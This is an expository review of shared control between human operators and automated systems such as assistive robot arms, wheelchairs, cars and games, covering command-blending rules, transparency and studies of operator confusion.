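# Explaining the Actions of an AI That Shares Control with a Human Operator

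## How a person and a machine share control

In shared control, a person and an automated system command the same machine at the same time, and a rule in the software combines their commands into one motion. A robot arm driven by a joystick is a typical example. Suppose a person with little use of their hands pushes the joystick toward a cup on a table. The software estimates which object the person wants and adds its own commands to help the arm reach it. For most of the way, the arm goes roughly where the person pushes. Then it swings away from the cup, even though the joystick still points straight at it.

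When an arm moves away from the object the user wants, there may be a good reason. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, give the example of an arm that temporarily moves away from the right object to get around a joint limit. The detour helps the user, but a user who doesn't know about the limit may well conclude that the software has picked the wrong object, which is sometimes true. Sometimes the software correctly identifies the user's goal and steers elsewhere by design. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, programmed an arm to pull toward the right-hand of two bottles while the user steers toward the left-hand one, for example because the left one is too heavy or because the system can locate the right one more reliably. If the user insists, the arm gives way. These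 cases can look identical to the user, who should wait during a detour, push back if the software has picked the wrong object, and reconsider the choice of bottle if the arm is pulling toward the other one by design.

### What counts as shared control

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) surveys 55 systems and defines shared control as a human and an artificial actor controlling the same system through a common interface, directly and in real time. The common interface is the main requirement that separates shared control from advice. Apple's Maps application, running in a car, only gives advice. It suggests destinations from the driver's calendar, but it does not operate the steering or the pedals, even if the driver follows every suggestion.

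The systems that meet the definition come from six fields: games, driving, creative tools, mobility aids, remote-controlled robots and surgery. A smart wheelchair adjusts its user's joystick command to steer away from an obstacle. A lane-keeping assistant uses a motor to turn the steering wheel while the driver's hands are on it. A surgical instrument called Micron filters the tremor out of a surgeon's hand movements before they reach the tip of the tool. The driver, the surgeon and the wheelchair user are each an operator, the person who shares control with the machine.

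The older alternative is traded control, in which the person and the system take turns. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces the distinction to the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 described control as shared when human and computer work on the same task at the same time, and traded when they work on it at different times. A driver trades control by switching on an automated driving system, watching it, and taking the wheel back when it reaches its limits. A car can combine shared and traded control. If a motor helps to turn the wheel while adaptive cruise control holds the distance to the car ahead, the driver shares control of the steering and has traded control of the speed to the system.

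Supervision is an even looser arrangement, in which the human sets intermediate goals and the robot reaches them by itself. Ferrell and Sheridan described it in 1967 for remote robots. Warnings and decision aids also fall outside shared control, according to *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018), because they only help the human perceive the situation, not act.

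Researchers disagree about what counts as shared control. Abbink and his co-authors require that either party could do the task alone under ideal circumstances, but Cimolino and Graham do not. That requirement excludes the computer that keeps an unstable military aircraft in the air, since no pilot could fly the aircraft without it. Cimolino and Graham also include Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot among their 55 systems. It drives on the highway under the driver's supervision, which looks like plain traded control by the criteria of de Winter and colleagues. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists use "shared" for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the human still matters. The narrow sense is the useful one here, in which control is shared while both parties' commands affect the same task at the same moment.

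A single task can move in and out of shared control. In a demonstration from *Assistron* (2026), a robot arm ran on its own for more than half of the execution time, and the operator used the joystick to help when needed, for instance to back the arm away from a drawer.

The terms "shared control" and "shared autonomy" have no settled difference in meaning. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed the first systems called "shared control" in the early 1970s, and "shared autonomy" appeared in robotics nearly twenty years later, also for work in space. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) review several attempts to distinguish the terms, then treat them as interchangeable. Robotics papers, though, tend to use "shared autonomy" when the system estimates the person's goal.

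### Around the loop

*A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (Losey, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) divides shared control into detecting the human's intent, arbitrating between human and robot, and giving the human feedback. It depicts arbitration as a knob that turns control toward one party or the other. Together with the steps between them, these parts form a loop that runs many times a second. Two laboratory arms show how much the same steps can vary. Brooks and Szafir's arm helps its operator grasp objects on a table, and Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer one in *SAPS*.

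The control loop starts with the operator's input, which usually specifies less than the full motion the robot has to make. Brooks and Szafir gave their participants a PlayStation controller with two modes, one for moving the robot's hand and one for rotating it, so a command at any moment specified only half of the movement. The input is also noisy. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that people overshoot and correct themselves, or push the stick the wrong way. Joysticks, keyboards and similar devices are still the most common way to give input. Hagenow and colleagues found them in 54 of the 195 papers they reviewed from 2020 to 2024.

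The next step is intent inference, in which the machine continually estimates what the operator is trying to do. Brooks and Szafir's software keeps a probability for each object on the table, updates it after every command, and starts to assist once one object passes 50 per cent. Zhou and colleagues' arm instead runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. No part of their system infers a goal from the operator's joystick movements, so it has no inferred goal to report if the operator asks for one.

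The machine then forms its own command. In Brooks and Szafir's system, this is the movement that brings the robot's hand closest to a grasp demonstrated by an expert and stored as two or three points along a path. On Zhou and colleagues' real arm, the network computes eight actions at a time, about twice a second, while the control loop runs fifteen times a second. The machine's command may therefore be based on a camera image about half a second old, while the operator's is always current.

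Next comes arbitration, the rule that turns the two commands into the one the arm carries out. The arm then moves, and the operator receives feedback. The operator can always see the arm move, directly or on a screen. In haptic shared control, where both parties apply force to the same handle or wheel, the operator also feels the machine's command. When software mixes the two commands instead, the operator can't feel the machine's command through the stick, and many of the systems in Cimolino and Graham's survey offer no other signal in its place.

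Abbink and colleagues regard that as a design fault. Their first principle for shared control is that each party should perceive directly how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting for the machine's motion to reveal it. A robot arm whose joystick gives no feedback breaks this principle, because the operator learns of the machine's command only from the arm's motion, which already combines both commands. The operator has to choose the next push on that basis. If the system infers intent, it then uses that push as new evidence about the goal, and the cycle repeats.

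### Blending two commands or selecting one

The simplest arbitration rule is a weighted average, known as linear blending:

$$u = \alpha u_r + (1 - \alpha) u_h$$

Here u_h is the operator's command, u_r is the machine's, and u is the command the arm executes. The blending weight α is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the operator alone) to 1 (the machine alone). The commands may be velocities, forces or positions, as long as both are of the same kind. Dragan and Srinivasa gave the idea its standard form in 2013 and called it policy blending. *BlenDAgger* (2026) still uses the same formula, with the same meaning of α, for corrections that a person makes while teaching a robot. The meaning of α varies between papers, however. In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), α is the human's share and the robot's is 1 − α. The difference doesn't affect the result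 there because α is a constant 0.5.

For example, if the operator commands 0.2 metres per second to the right and the machine commands 0.2 metres per second forward, then at α = 0.5 the arm gets half of each, 0.1 to the right and 0.1 forward. By Pythagoras, its speed is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14 metres per second. The arm moves diagonally, in a direction and at a speed that neither party commanded. The table gives the result for the same two hypothetical commands at the weights that Brooks and Szafir used in their experiment.

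| Blending weight α | Rightward (m/s) | Forward (m/s) | Speed (m/s) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 18° forward of right |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 45° forward of right |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.198 | 0.20 | 89° forward of right |

The diagonal motion is even harder to explain than a fully autonomous robot's action, because the operator and the machine both produced it. An account of the machine's command ("forward, to clear an obstacle") explains only part of the motion. A full answer to "why did the arm go that way?" needs the operator's command, the machine's command, the weight, and the reasons for the machine's command. If the system also infers intent, the operator's push affects the result twice, once directly as u_h and once as evidence that helps determine u_r.

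Nor can the operator work backwards from what they see. Suppose they know their own command and watch the arm move 0.1 to the right and 0.1 forward. Rearranging the formula gives the machine's command as

$$u_r = \frac{u - (1 - \alpha) u_h}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5, the machine commanded 0.2 forward, as in the example. With α = 1, the operator's push had no effect and the machine commanded the diagonal motion. With α = 0.25, the machine commanded 0.4 forward and 0.2 to the left, and the leftward part opposed the operator's push. All three cases produce the same motion, so an operator who does not know the weight α cannot tell which one occurred.

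Many systems make this harder by changing the weight as they go. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, distinguish fixed weights from adaptive ones, which may depend on how close an obstacle is or, very commonly, on how confident the system is about the operator's intent: the greater the confidence, the larger the machine's share. Zhou and colleagues tried a rule based on agreement instead. It sets

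$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

where θ is the angle between the two commands. For commands at right angles, as in the example, this gives exactly 0.5. It is steep on either side of that. At 60 degrees the machine's share is already about 95 per cent, and at 120 degrees it is about 5 per cent. An operator who swings the stick through that range hands over nearly all of the control, or takes nearly all of it back, quite possibly without noticing that anything of the kind has happened.

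Operators need fewer inputs as the machine's weight, α, increases. Brooks and Szafir's 27 participants needed an average of 89 separate inputs per successful grasp without assistance, 85 at α = 0.25, 65 at α = 0.5 and 44 at α = 0.99. Every participant did the unassisted round first, so some of the improvement over that round may come from practice, but the other three rounds came in random order. The weight also affects the arm's speed. When the operator lets go of the stick, u_h is zero, and at α = 0.5 Brooks and Szafir's arm moves at half the speed the machine commanded. On Zhou and colleagues' arm, α jumps to 1 when the operator gives no input, so the machine has full control.

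Cimolino and Graham classify systems by whether they *combine* the two parties' commands, so that both always contribute to the result, or *select* one party's command and drop the other's. Of the 55 systems, 42 combine and 13 select, and none of the eight surgical systems selects. Combining can happen in software, as in linear blending, or physically, as when a driver and a lane-keeping motor turn the same wheel and it follows the stronger force. Selection can favour either side. One lane-keeping assistant in the survey ignores the driver's steering when it might take the car beyond the system's limits on stability or lane position. Zhou and colleagues' "takeover" rule instead drops the machine's command as soon as the operator touches the stick.

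In the example, selection would send the arm either straight to the right or straight forward, at the full 0.2 metres per second. The motion then follows one party's command, so the operator's question changes from "how much of this was me?" to "whose command was that, and why not mine?" Selection is close to traded control. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) distinguishes the two by duration, since selection can switch at any moment, while in traded control the robot takes over for a whole sub-task. The paper also describes a family of rules that use no explicit weight and instead find the shared command by solving an optimisation problem, such as finding the smallest change to the operator's command that still avoids a collision.

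Nikolaidis and his co-authors go further than any of these. The operator's joystick input only updates the software's estimate of what the operator wants, and the software alone determines how the robot arm moves. It is arguable whether this still counts as sharing control, although the operator may not be able to tell the difference, because the arm responds when they push the joystick.

The best rule seems to depend on the task. Zhou and colleagues had 14 people try three rules without telling them which one was active. In simulation, the unaided joystick and an equal blend each succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts, takeover in 65.5 per cent and the agreement rule in 75 per cent. On the real arm, with 13 of the participants, the unaided joystick succeeded in 34.5 per cent of attempts, the equal blend in 64.3, the agreement rule in 67.2 and takeover in 77.4. They tested each rule's success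 against unaided control but not against the other rules, so the ranking among the three is only suggestive. The equal blend probably did poorly in simulation because one of the tasks required the operator to push steadily against the machine's command, and averaging two opposed commands produces little movement.

### Two opposite meanings of transparency

Engineers who want the operator to cope with all this often say that the system should be transparent, but the word has two opposing meanings in this field. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls them "seeing-through" and "seeing-into".

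Some machines are transparent, meaning that the operator does not notice them. The operator of a transparent remote robot handles distant objects as if touching them directly, and a transparent exoskeleton follows its wearer's limbs without any resistance that the wearer can feel. Micron is also transparent, since a surgeon can feel in complete control while the instrument removes a tremor that they may not know they have. Cimolino and Graham describe an even purer example, an armband that stimulates the forearm muscles so that the wearer's hand closes on a falling ruler with superhuman timing. Its designers deliberately delayed the stimulus because the wearer might not feel that they had caught the ruler if their hand closed before they noticed it falling.

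A machine that the operator can see into instead shows its own part in the work, including what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The armband is designed not to do this. One system can have both aims, since an operator may want a remote arm with no perceptible delay and also a clear view of what the assistance is doing. But for the assistance itself, the designer has to choose between hiding the machine's contribution and showing it. From here on, transparency means how far the operator can see into the machine.

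Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, call "transparency" a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's phrase for a term that holds many meanings. They found that one research tradition had many mature methods for making a machine unobtrusive to the hand, while the other had only a few recent methods for making its behaviour observable, predictable or explainable.

It is better to distinguish transparency from explanation, although some of the definitions that Alonso and de la Puente collected equate transparency with the robot explaining its actions. Transparency is a property of the machine, display and operator together, and it comes in degrees. An explanation is a signal, picture or sentence that gives the operator a reason for what the machine did or is about to do. Explanations are one way to make a system more transparent, and Alonso and de la Puente name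 interface design and training as others.

When the arm swings away from the cup, a gauge showing the current value of α would make the arm more transparent, because the operator could see how much of the motion was the machine's, but it would give no reason for the swing. The sentence "backing off to free the elbow joint" gives a reason, but it helps only if it is true. If the software had targeted the wrong object, the same sentence would still sound like an explanation, and the operator would wait for the arm to come back to the cup.

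## What the operator needs to know

Pilots of highly automated airliners most often asked three things about the automation: what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. In *Automation Confusion*, Cimolino, Chen and colleagues (2023) recall these questions from research on flight decks and point out that people answer them from a mental model, their own working idea of how the system behaves. A pilot with a wrong mental model still arrives at an answer and has no particular reason to doubt it. The same is true of a person at a joystick who sees the robot arm swing away from the cup and concludes that the software has picked another object.

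### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) gives a very similar list for military robots. It builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which divides a person's grasp of a changing scene into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. The paper's model, SAT, sets out what a display should provide to support each part. The last column of the table applies the model to the arm.

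| Level | Pilots' question | What the display provides | Example for the robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing? | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Reaching for the cup, moving left |
| 2 | Why is it doing that? | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | The elbow joint is near its limit |
| 3 | What will it do next? | Predicted outcome, chance of success, uncertainty | Back on course in two seconds |

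In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one before, whereas the levels of SAT are separate, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, not the reasons.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews experiments that added the levels step by step. Mercado and colleagues had students review plans that a software agent proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles. The students performed best, and were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, when the display covered all three levels. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment but separated the agent's uncertainty from its other predictions. Students again performed best when the display showed everything, although they took longer to respond.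 In a third experiment, with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad, showing the uncertainty brought no further benefit.

More detail can also make an explanation less useful. In a simulated convoy mission, participants made better route decisions when the software gave a reason for a suggested detour, such as dense fog ahead. When the message also gave the age of the information ("1 hour"), the improvement disappeared, possibly because participants didn't know how to interpret the number.

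In all of these experiments, the person either watched an agent or decided whether to follow its suggestions. SAT is meant to help such a person decide whether to step in. The operator of a shared arm is pushing the joystick the whole time, so they have already stepped in and have to decide which way to push next.

The 2018 paper extends SAT to agents that work as teammates. The extended version also displays which tasks belong to the human, the agent or both, and each side keeps the other informed. This is closer to shared control, but when both contribute to the same movement, the operator still needs to know what each is contributing.

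### What sharing control adds

Under linear blending, the operator knows their own command, u_h, and can see the resulting motion, u. The three levels of SAT describe the machine's command, u_r, but they leave out the blending weight α and do not separate the machine's own goal from the goal it has inferred for the operator. An operator who shares control therefore has several questions that a supervisor does not.

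One thing the operator needs to know is which goal the machine has inferred from their input. Alonso and de la Puente use the term "robot-of-human transparency" for a robot's awareness of information about the person, as opposed to what the robot reveals about itself. The machine's own goal can differ from the one it has inferred for the operator. When Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot arm pulls toward the right-hand bottle, a display of the machine's goal would show that bottle whether the arm was pulling toward it by design or because the software had misread the joystick. The operator can distinguish these cases only if the display also shows which bottle the software has inferred they want.

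It helps the operator to see the probability that the software assigns to each object they might want. Suppose it gives the bowl 55 per cent and the cup 45. Brooks and Szafir's system would start to help with the bowl, because the bowl has passed 50 per cent. An operator who wants the cup and can see both numbers knows that the estimate is close and that a firm push toward the cup may change it.

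The operator may also ask which part of the motion is theirs. By the blending formula, it is (1 − α)u_h, which is 0.1 metres per second to the right in the earlier example of a diagonal motion at α = 0.5. But the operator may want to know what would have happened if they had not pushed, and that can have a different answer. On Zhou and colleagues' arm, the machine takes over when the operator lets go, so the arm would have moved forward at the machine's full 0.2 metres per second instead of 0.1. The push therefore added 0.1 metres per second of rightward motion and took away the same amount of forward motion. Both answers are correct, and a display that draws the operator's share as an arrow has to use one of them.

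When the arm departs from the operator's command, the operator wants to know why. Alonso and de la Puente report that the US defence research agency DARPA expects explainable systems to answer why they did one thing "and not something else". In shared control, the "something else" is clearly the command the operator has just given. If the arm swings away from the cup, "The elbow joint is near its limit" explains why it isn't going straight there, while "Moving to the grasp position" only describes what it is doing.

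The operator also needs to know how much authority the machine currently has, which in linear blending is the value of α. This value may have just changed, and an operator who doesn't notice when assistance begins may keep correcting a path that the software is already correcting.

Finally, the operator needs to know how to take control back. The obvious thing to try is pushing the joystick the other way. Suppose the machine commands 0.2 metres per second forward, toward the wrong object, and the operator pushes straight back at the same speed. What happens depends on the arbitration rule:

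| Rule | What the arm does |
|---|---|
| Fixed blend, α = 0.5 | Stands still |
| Fixed blend, α = 0.99 | Continues forward at 0.196 m/s |
| Agreement rule (Zhou and colleagues) | Moves back at 0.199 m/s |
| Takeover rule (Zhou and colleagues) | Moves back at 0.2 m/s |

At α = 0.99 the operator can't stop the arm with the joystick, so they need a switch. At α = 0.5 they can stop it with the joystick, but they might well think it had jammed. They can't tell which rule is in force from the feel of an ordinary joystick.

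### Players who could not tell what they controlled

It seems reasonable to expect that operators will understand the division of control if somebody explains it in advance and the display keeps them informed. Cimolino and colleagues tried this in two video games with ten adults aged 23 to 57, none of whom had played more than 100 hours of video games in their lives.

Both games used a single button, the space bar. In *Ninja Showdown*, a variant of rock, paper, scissors, pressing the space bar made the player's ninja, Emi, attack with a sword. If the player did not press it, the automation chose a bomb or a dart. In *Spelunky*, the automation moved an explorer through caves and selected a whip, a rope or a bomb, and the player pressed the space bar to make the explorer use it.

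Before each game, a researcher told the players what the space bar did and that the character would do other things on its own, and a tutorial also explained this. During play, a thought bubble beside Emi showed the attack the automation intended, and a speech bubble showed the one it had settled on. In *Spelunky*, a thought bubble showed the item the space bar would trigger, and a voice said "Nah" or "Huh" when a press had no effect. In SAT terms, the cues covered what the automation was doing and what it would do next, but gave no reasons.

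All ten managed to play for about 15 minutes per game, but nine became confused about the controls at least once. Cimolino and colleagues sorted the errors into five types, using recordings of the games, what the players said as they played, and interviews afterwards.

The most telling type of error is over-attribution, in which players believed they controlled something the automation did. One player guessed that the B key controlled the bomb, and her guess seemed to be confirmed when she pressed it and Emi happened to produce a bomb. Eight of the ten players at some point pressed the space bar to make the explorer jump or pick up items, which only the automation could do. The opposite error, under-attribution, also occurred. A player who expected the space bar to produce a bomb but got a sword concluded that she controlled neither ninja.

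In the remaining types, players had the wrong rule for what they saw, or no rule. Some invented rules. For example, five players believed Emi's thought bubble predicted the opponent's next attack. They chose moves to beat that attack without looking at the opponent, and were surprised when they lost. Another player's rule was too simple. He knew that the space bar made the explorer do something useful, and pressed it so often that he seldom saw which item was coming. A player who had no rule for the bombs pressed the space bar to kill a snake, and was alarmed when the explorer threw a bomb instead.

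The thought bubble was accurate and appeared at the right time, but half the players still took it to be about someone else. Anyone who designs explanations faces the same risk. If a robot arm's software highlights a cup on a screen, the operator could take this to mean that the software has detected the cup, that it has inferred that the operator wants the cup, or that the arm is about to move towards it.

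Players also found it hard to give up false beliefs, because the automation sometimes did what they wanted just after an irrelevant key press. One player pressed the left or right side of the space bar to steer the explorer. She knew that this should make no difference, but it sometimes seemed to work, and she never entirely gave it up. The players with the most accurate mental models alternated between pressing the button and watching what happened when they didn't. An operator can try this with a robot arm by letting go of the joystick. But if the arm then takes full control, letting go also changes the arbitration, so the test is misleading about how the two commands normally combine.

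Ten people are enough to show that these errors occur, but not how common they are. Only one participant tried a game without the automation, and she did so afterwards and could not get past the first platforms of *Spelunky*. Without a proper comparison, Cimolino and colleagues could not separate confusion about the automation from confusion about the games. People who had hardly played before may not have known conventions such as thought bubbles. The interviewer also asked whether players had ever believed that they controlled particular actions, including ones they could not control, which might have encouraged some to report a belief they had barely held. On the other hand, either the player or the automation controlled each action in these games at any moment, and attribution ought to be harder when a motion blends input from both.

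In a later study, *Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments* (Mascetti, Manzoni and colleagues, 2026), 13 participants played *Rocket League*, a form of football with cars. Each participant chose which actions to keep, such as steering or accelerating, and which to give to or share with a copilot. They then played one match of about five minutes with a human copilot and one with a software copilot.

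Four participants forgot which actions were theirs. One could not understand why the car kept jumping, although he had assigned jumping to the copilot. Two others credited or blamed themselves for what the copilot did. One, who shared the jump control, thought he had made a good jump that the software had made, and the other blamed herself for failures in actions that the copilot controlled. Some confusion also arose with the human copilot, so Mascetti and colleagues call it "collaboration confusion" and don't attribute it to automation alone.

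Players were also confused when they couldn't see the purpose of the software copilot's actions. The copilot had learned to beat other software, and it used moves that beginners do not know. In one match, it steered away from the ball to refill the car's boost fuel, and the player could not understand why. In another, a player was reversing toward a ball behind him when the copilot jumped, because a car can turn faster in the air. He did not follow and landed facing the wrong way.

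The match records also show that an agreed division of control may be a poor guide to who does the work. One participant shared the jump control with each copilot. He jumped 22 times to the human copilot's 13, but only 4 times to the software copilot's 72. He felt that the software gave him more support, although the settings were identical.

Several participants wanted the copilot to signal what it was going to do. One suggested on-screen arrows to show when it was about to intervene, and another wanted it to tell her in words. Mascetti and colleagues did not test either idea, and the thought bubbles in *Ninja Showdown* are a reason not to assume that arrows would be enough. The comparison with a human copilot is also limited, because the same researcher was the human copilot in every match and played far worse than the software.

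### Who changes the level of control

Some systems save the operator work by deciding how much authority the machine should have, but operators may not keep track of changes they did not make. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a remote robot in a simulated office. Participants drove the robot themselves at the low level of automation and only monitored it at the high level. In one condition the participant decided when to switch levels, and in the other the robot did. Participants also had a second task to do at the same time.

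The researchers recorded completion time, collisions, time spent driving by hand and performance on the second task, and asked participants about their workload, trust, ease of use and situation awareness. When the robot did the switching, participants worked more efficiently and with less effort, but reported lower situation awareness, than when they did it themselves. Because participants rated their own awareness, the ratings show how well informed they felt, and people can feel well informed and be wrong, as the players of *Ninja Showdown* were.

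The difference may arise because a person who has just switched the robot to manual knows how much authority it has, while someone whose robot switches by itself has to notice the change. The participants may also have spent more time driving when they chose the mode themselves, and driving keeps a person's attention on the robot's surroundings.

The office experiment used traded control. In shared control, an adaptive blending weight does much the same thing as robot-initiated switching, but without a clear moment of handover. A weight that drifts from 0.3 to 0.8 during a single reach is probably harder to notice than a switch from driving to watching, though the office experiment isn't evidence for this.

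*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) found that performance in a pure navigation task was equal whether only the operator could switch the level of autonomy or both the operator and the AI could. Operators also improved with practice, both at navigating and at a distracting second task, so differences among beginners may partly reflect how much training they have had.

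### Before, during and after the action

An operator needs some information before the action starts. Anti-lock brakes pump themselves, but in survey data from 1998 cited by Cimolino and colleagues, 18 per cent of drivers who had them thought they had to pump the pedal to activate the system. A driver has no time to learn otherwise during an emergency stop. Similarly, nobody told the first pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX about a system that could push the nose down, so they had to discover it in the air. The operator of an arm should learn beforehand what the assistance can do, when it starts and how to take back control. Cimolino and colleagues also recommend telling people what to do when they dislike the automation's choice. One of their players wanted a key to reject Emi's weapon, until she realised that the space bar already did this by forcing a sword.

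There is little time during the action, so Chen and colleagues' suggestion of dropping the reasons is attractive, and it works when the operator can tell what to do next from the goal and path alone. In the detour around the joint limit, if the display shows that the arm is still heading for the cup and will be back on course in two seconds, the operator can wait without hearing about the elbow. With the two bottles, the operator needs the reason. If the display shows only that the arm's goal is the right-hand bottle and the path it will take there, the operator can't tell whether to correct a mistake or reconsider their own choice. A few words such as "left bottle too heavy" would settle it.

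There is time for fuller reasons after the action, and they can improve the next attempt. The human copilot in Mascetti and colleagues' study naturally gave such reasons. After one tight turn, he told the player that he had just used the handbrake and that it let them turn faster. Pilots also looked back, asking how they had got into the current mode.

### The supervisor and the investigator

People other than the operator may need an explanation of the same motion. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who takes part in every decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in when necessary. The operator of a shared arm is in the loop, while a technician who watches over ten such arms is on the loop. The technician needs to know enough about the state of each arm and its surroundings to see which one needs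 help, but can hardly follow ten blending weights and has no use for a display of which part of each motion came from the joystick.

An accident investigator depends on records. Alonso and de la Puente describe a proposal to equip robots with an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders. Since the motion of a shared arm does not show who commanded what, the recorder would have to store both commands and the blending weight at every step, along with the software's estimates of the goal. On an arm like Zhou and colleagues', it should also store the camera image on which each machine command was based.

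Methnani and colleagues argue that the system's actions should also be traceable to the people who designed and deployed it. If the arm knocked over a cup because assistance began at a belief of 51 per cent, an investigator would want to know who set the threshold at 50 per cent and what testing they had done.

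## Why explanations are seldom given

Nobody seems to have measured how often shared-control systems give their operators reasons, but the closest surveys suggest that they rarely do. *Who's in charge here?* (Methnani and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on robots with variable autonomy, whose share of the control can change while they work. It found that transparency and explainability were "mostly overlooked" or not considered explicitly in that research. Where transparency wasn't considered explicitly, a robot may well still show its operator what it is doing without its designers calling this transparency. Variable autonomy also includes traded control, so the finding isn't specific to shared control.

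In their newer review of 195 papers, Hagenow and colleagues recorded each paper's input device, modelling approach, application, number of participants and measures of success. They did not record what information the operator received, so the review gives no figure for how often operators receive explanations. They conclude that researchers have concentrated on technical questions, such as when to request help and how to blend commands, and that "comparatively little research" addresses the quality of the interaction.

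They also sorted the papers by the main benefit to the human. In 111 papers the system improves the person's input, in 43 it reduces the amount of input, in 31 it saves the person's time, and in 10 it lets one person direct several robots. No category covers helping the person understand the machine, though the sample contains some work on it. Zhang and colleagues used haptic feedback to signal the robot's level of autonomy, which improved the user's experience. Jonnavittula and colleagues had the robot alter its movements to show how it was interpreting the person's input. The review may understate the amount of such work, because it covers three general robotics venues and leaves out the ACM/IEEE conference on human-robot interaction, where one would expect to find it.

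Cimolino and Graham's table of the 55 systems they classify gives a rough figure for older systems. Its "Influence" column records whether each party's commands affect the other's. In an Independent system, neither affects the other. In an Interpreted system, the machine responds to the person's commands, but not the reverse. In the other two classes, Guided and Codependent, the machine's command reaches the person as a signal, such as a force on the handle, an electrical pulse to the muscles or an image on a screen. The counts by field are as follows.

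| Field | Systems | Independent or Interpreted |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 8 | 7 |
| Driving | 9 | 4 |
| Creative tools | 12 | 4 |
| Mobility aids | 9 | 9 |
| Remote robots | 9 | 8 |
| Surgery | 8 | 0 |
| All | 55 | 32 |

In 32 of the 55 systems, the motion itself is the operator's only signal of the machine's command. The sharp contrast between mobility aids and surgery follows from the hardware. A surgeon and a surgical robot usually hold the same instrument, whereas a wheelchair's software changes the command after it leaves the joystick.

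The count is approximate. Cimolino and Graham looked for systems novel in some way, not for a representative sample, and some of their classifications are debatable. They list Dragan and Srinivasa's robot arm as Independent, although it predicts which object the user is reaching for, which sounds like Interpreted. That doesn't affect the total, which includes both classes. But they count the tremor filter Micron as Codependent, although they say the surgeon may not be aware of the tremor it removes.

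The other 23 systems do give a signal, but a signal alone does not explain why the AI acted. Haptic Intelligentsia is a hot glue gun for building sculptures, attached to a device that pushes it back whenever the user strays outside a shape stored in the software. The user can feel where the shape's surface is, but not why it is there. Cimolino and Graham also describe a driver who turns the wheel to change lanes and feels the lane-keeping motor turn it back, because the driver has not used the indicator. The force makes the disagreement obvious, but a driver who has forgotten the indicator might think that the car has detected something in the next lane.

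### Limits of time and attention

Some obstacles to explanation are physical. For example, speech is so much slower than control that no system could give a separate spoken reason for each command. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, saying "backing off to free the elbow joint" takes nearly three seconds, and in that time the control loop on Zhou and colleagues' robot arm runs more than forty times.

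An explanation would rarely need to change as often as the AI's commands, because reasons tend to last much longer than commands. A robot arm's elbow joint can stay near its limit throughout a detour, and a bottle that is too heavy at the start of a reach is still too heavy at the end. DJI's Mavic Air 2, a recreational drone, returns to a set location if it loses the pilot's signal for more than three seconds. The reason for the return applies until the connection comes back, so the pilot has plenty of time to read a few words on a screen.

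Speed is a barrier when an action ends before anyone could take in a sentence. A 30-centimetre ruler falls past the fingers in about a quarter of a second, so there is no time for words while the ruler-catching armband acts. In *Gekku Aim*, a racing game designed for children with cerebral palsy, the software aims the shot at the closest opponent once the player fires. Any explanation of these actions has to come before or after them. A beep or a vibration might fit in, but could convey little more than that the machine had acted.

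Operators can also follow only a limited number of information channels at once, particularly during safety-critical work, as Matsumoto and Riek (2022) point out in *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming*. They compare a marine biologist who inspects coral through a remote underwater vehicle with a health worker who examines a patient through a remote robot. The biologist may have nobody else to talk to, so audio messages from the vehicle could work well. But the health worker has to talk to the patient, which audio from the robot could disrupt. They add that clinicians in emergency departments already face interruptions as often as once every four minutes.

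Alonso and de la Puente note that the less autonomy a system has, the more information its operator has to process. An operator who shares control with an AI therefore probably has less attention to spare for explanations than one who watches a robot work by itself.

This is a good reason to keep explanations short and use a suitable channel, but not to leave them out. An operator whose eyes and ears are busy may still feel a vibration in the joystick. Matsumoto and Riek recommend that systems adapt how they communicate to the task, the surroundings and the person. Someone with low vision may prefer sound or touch, and one factory worker may want to follow every step of an assembly while another wants to know only when it is finished. Their paper sets out research problems and reports no experiment, so experiments that compare sparse and rich displays are a better guide to how much information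 is too much.

Explanations are also harder to give when the system infers the operator's goal, because the inferred goal can change with every push of the joystick. Suppose the estimated probability that the operator wants the cup moves between 49 and 51 per cent, with the rest on the bowl. Spoken announcements of each change would alternate between "cup" and "bowl" so often that the operator would switch them off.

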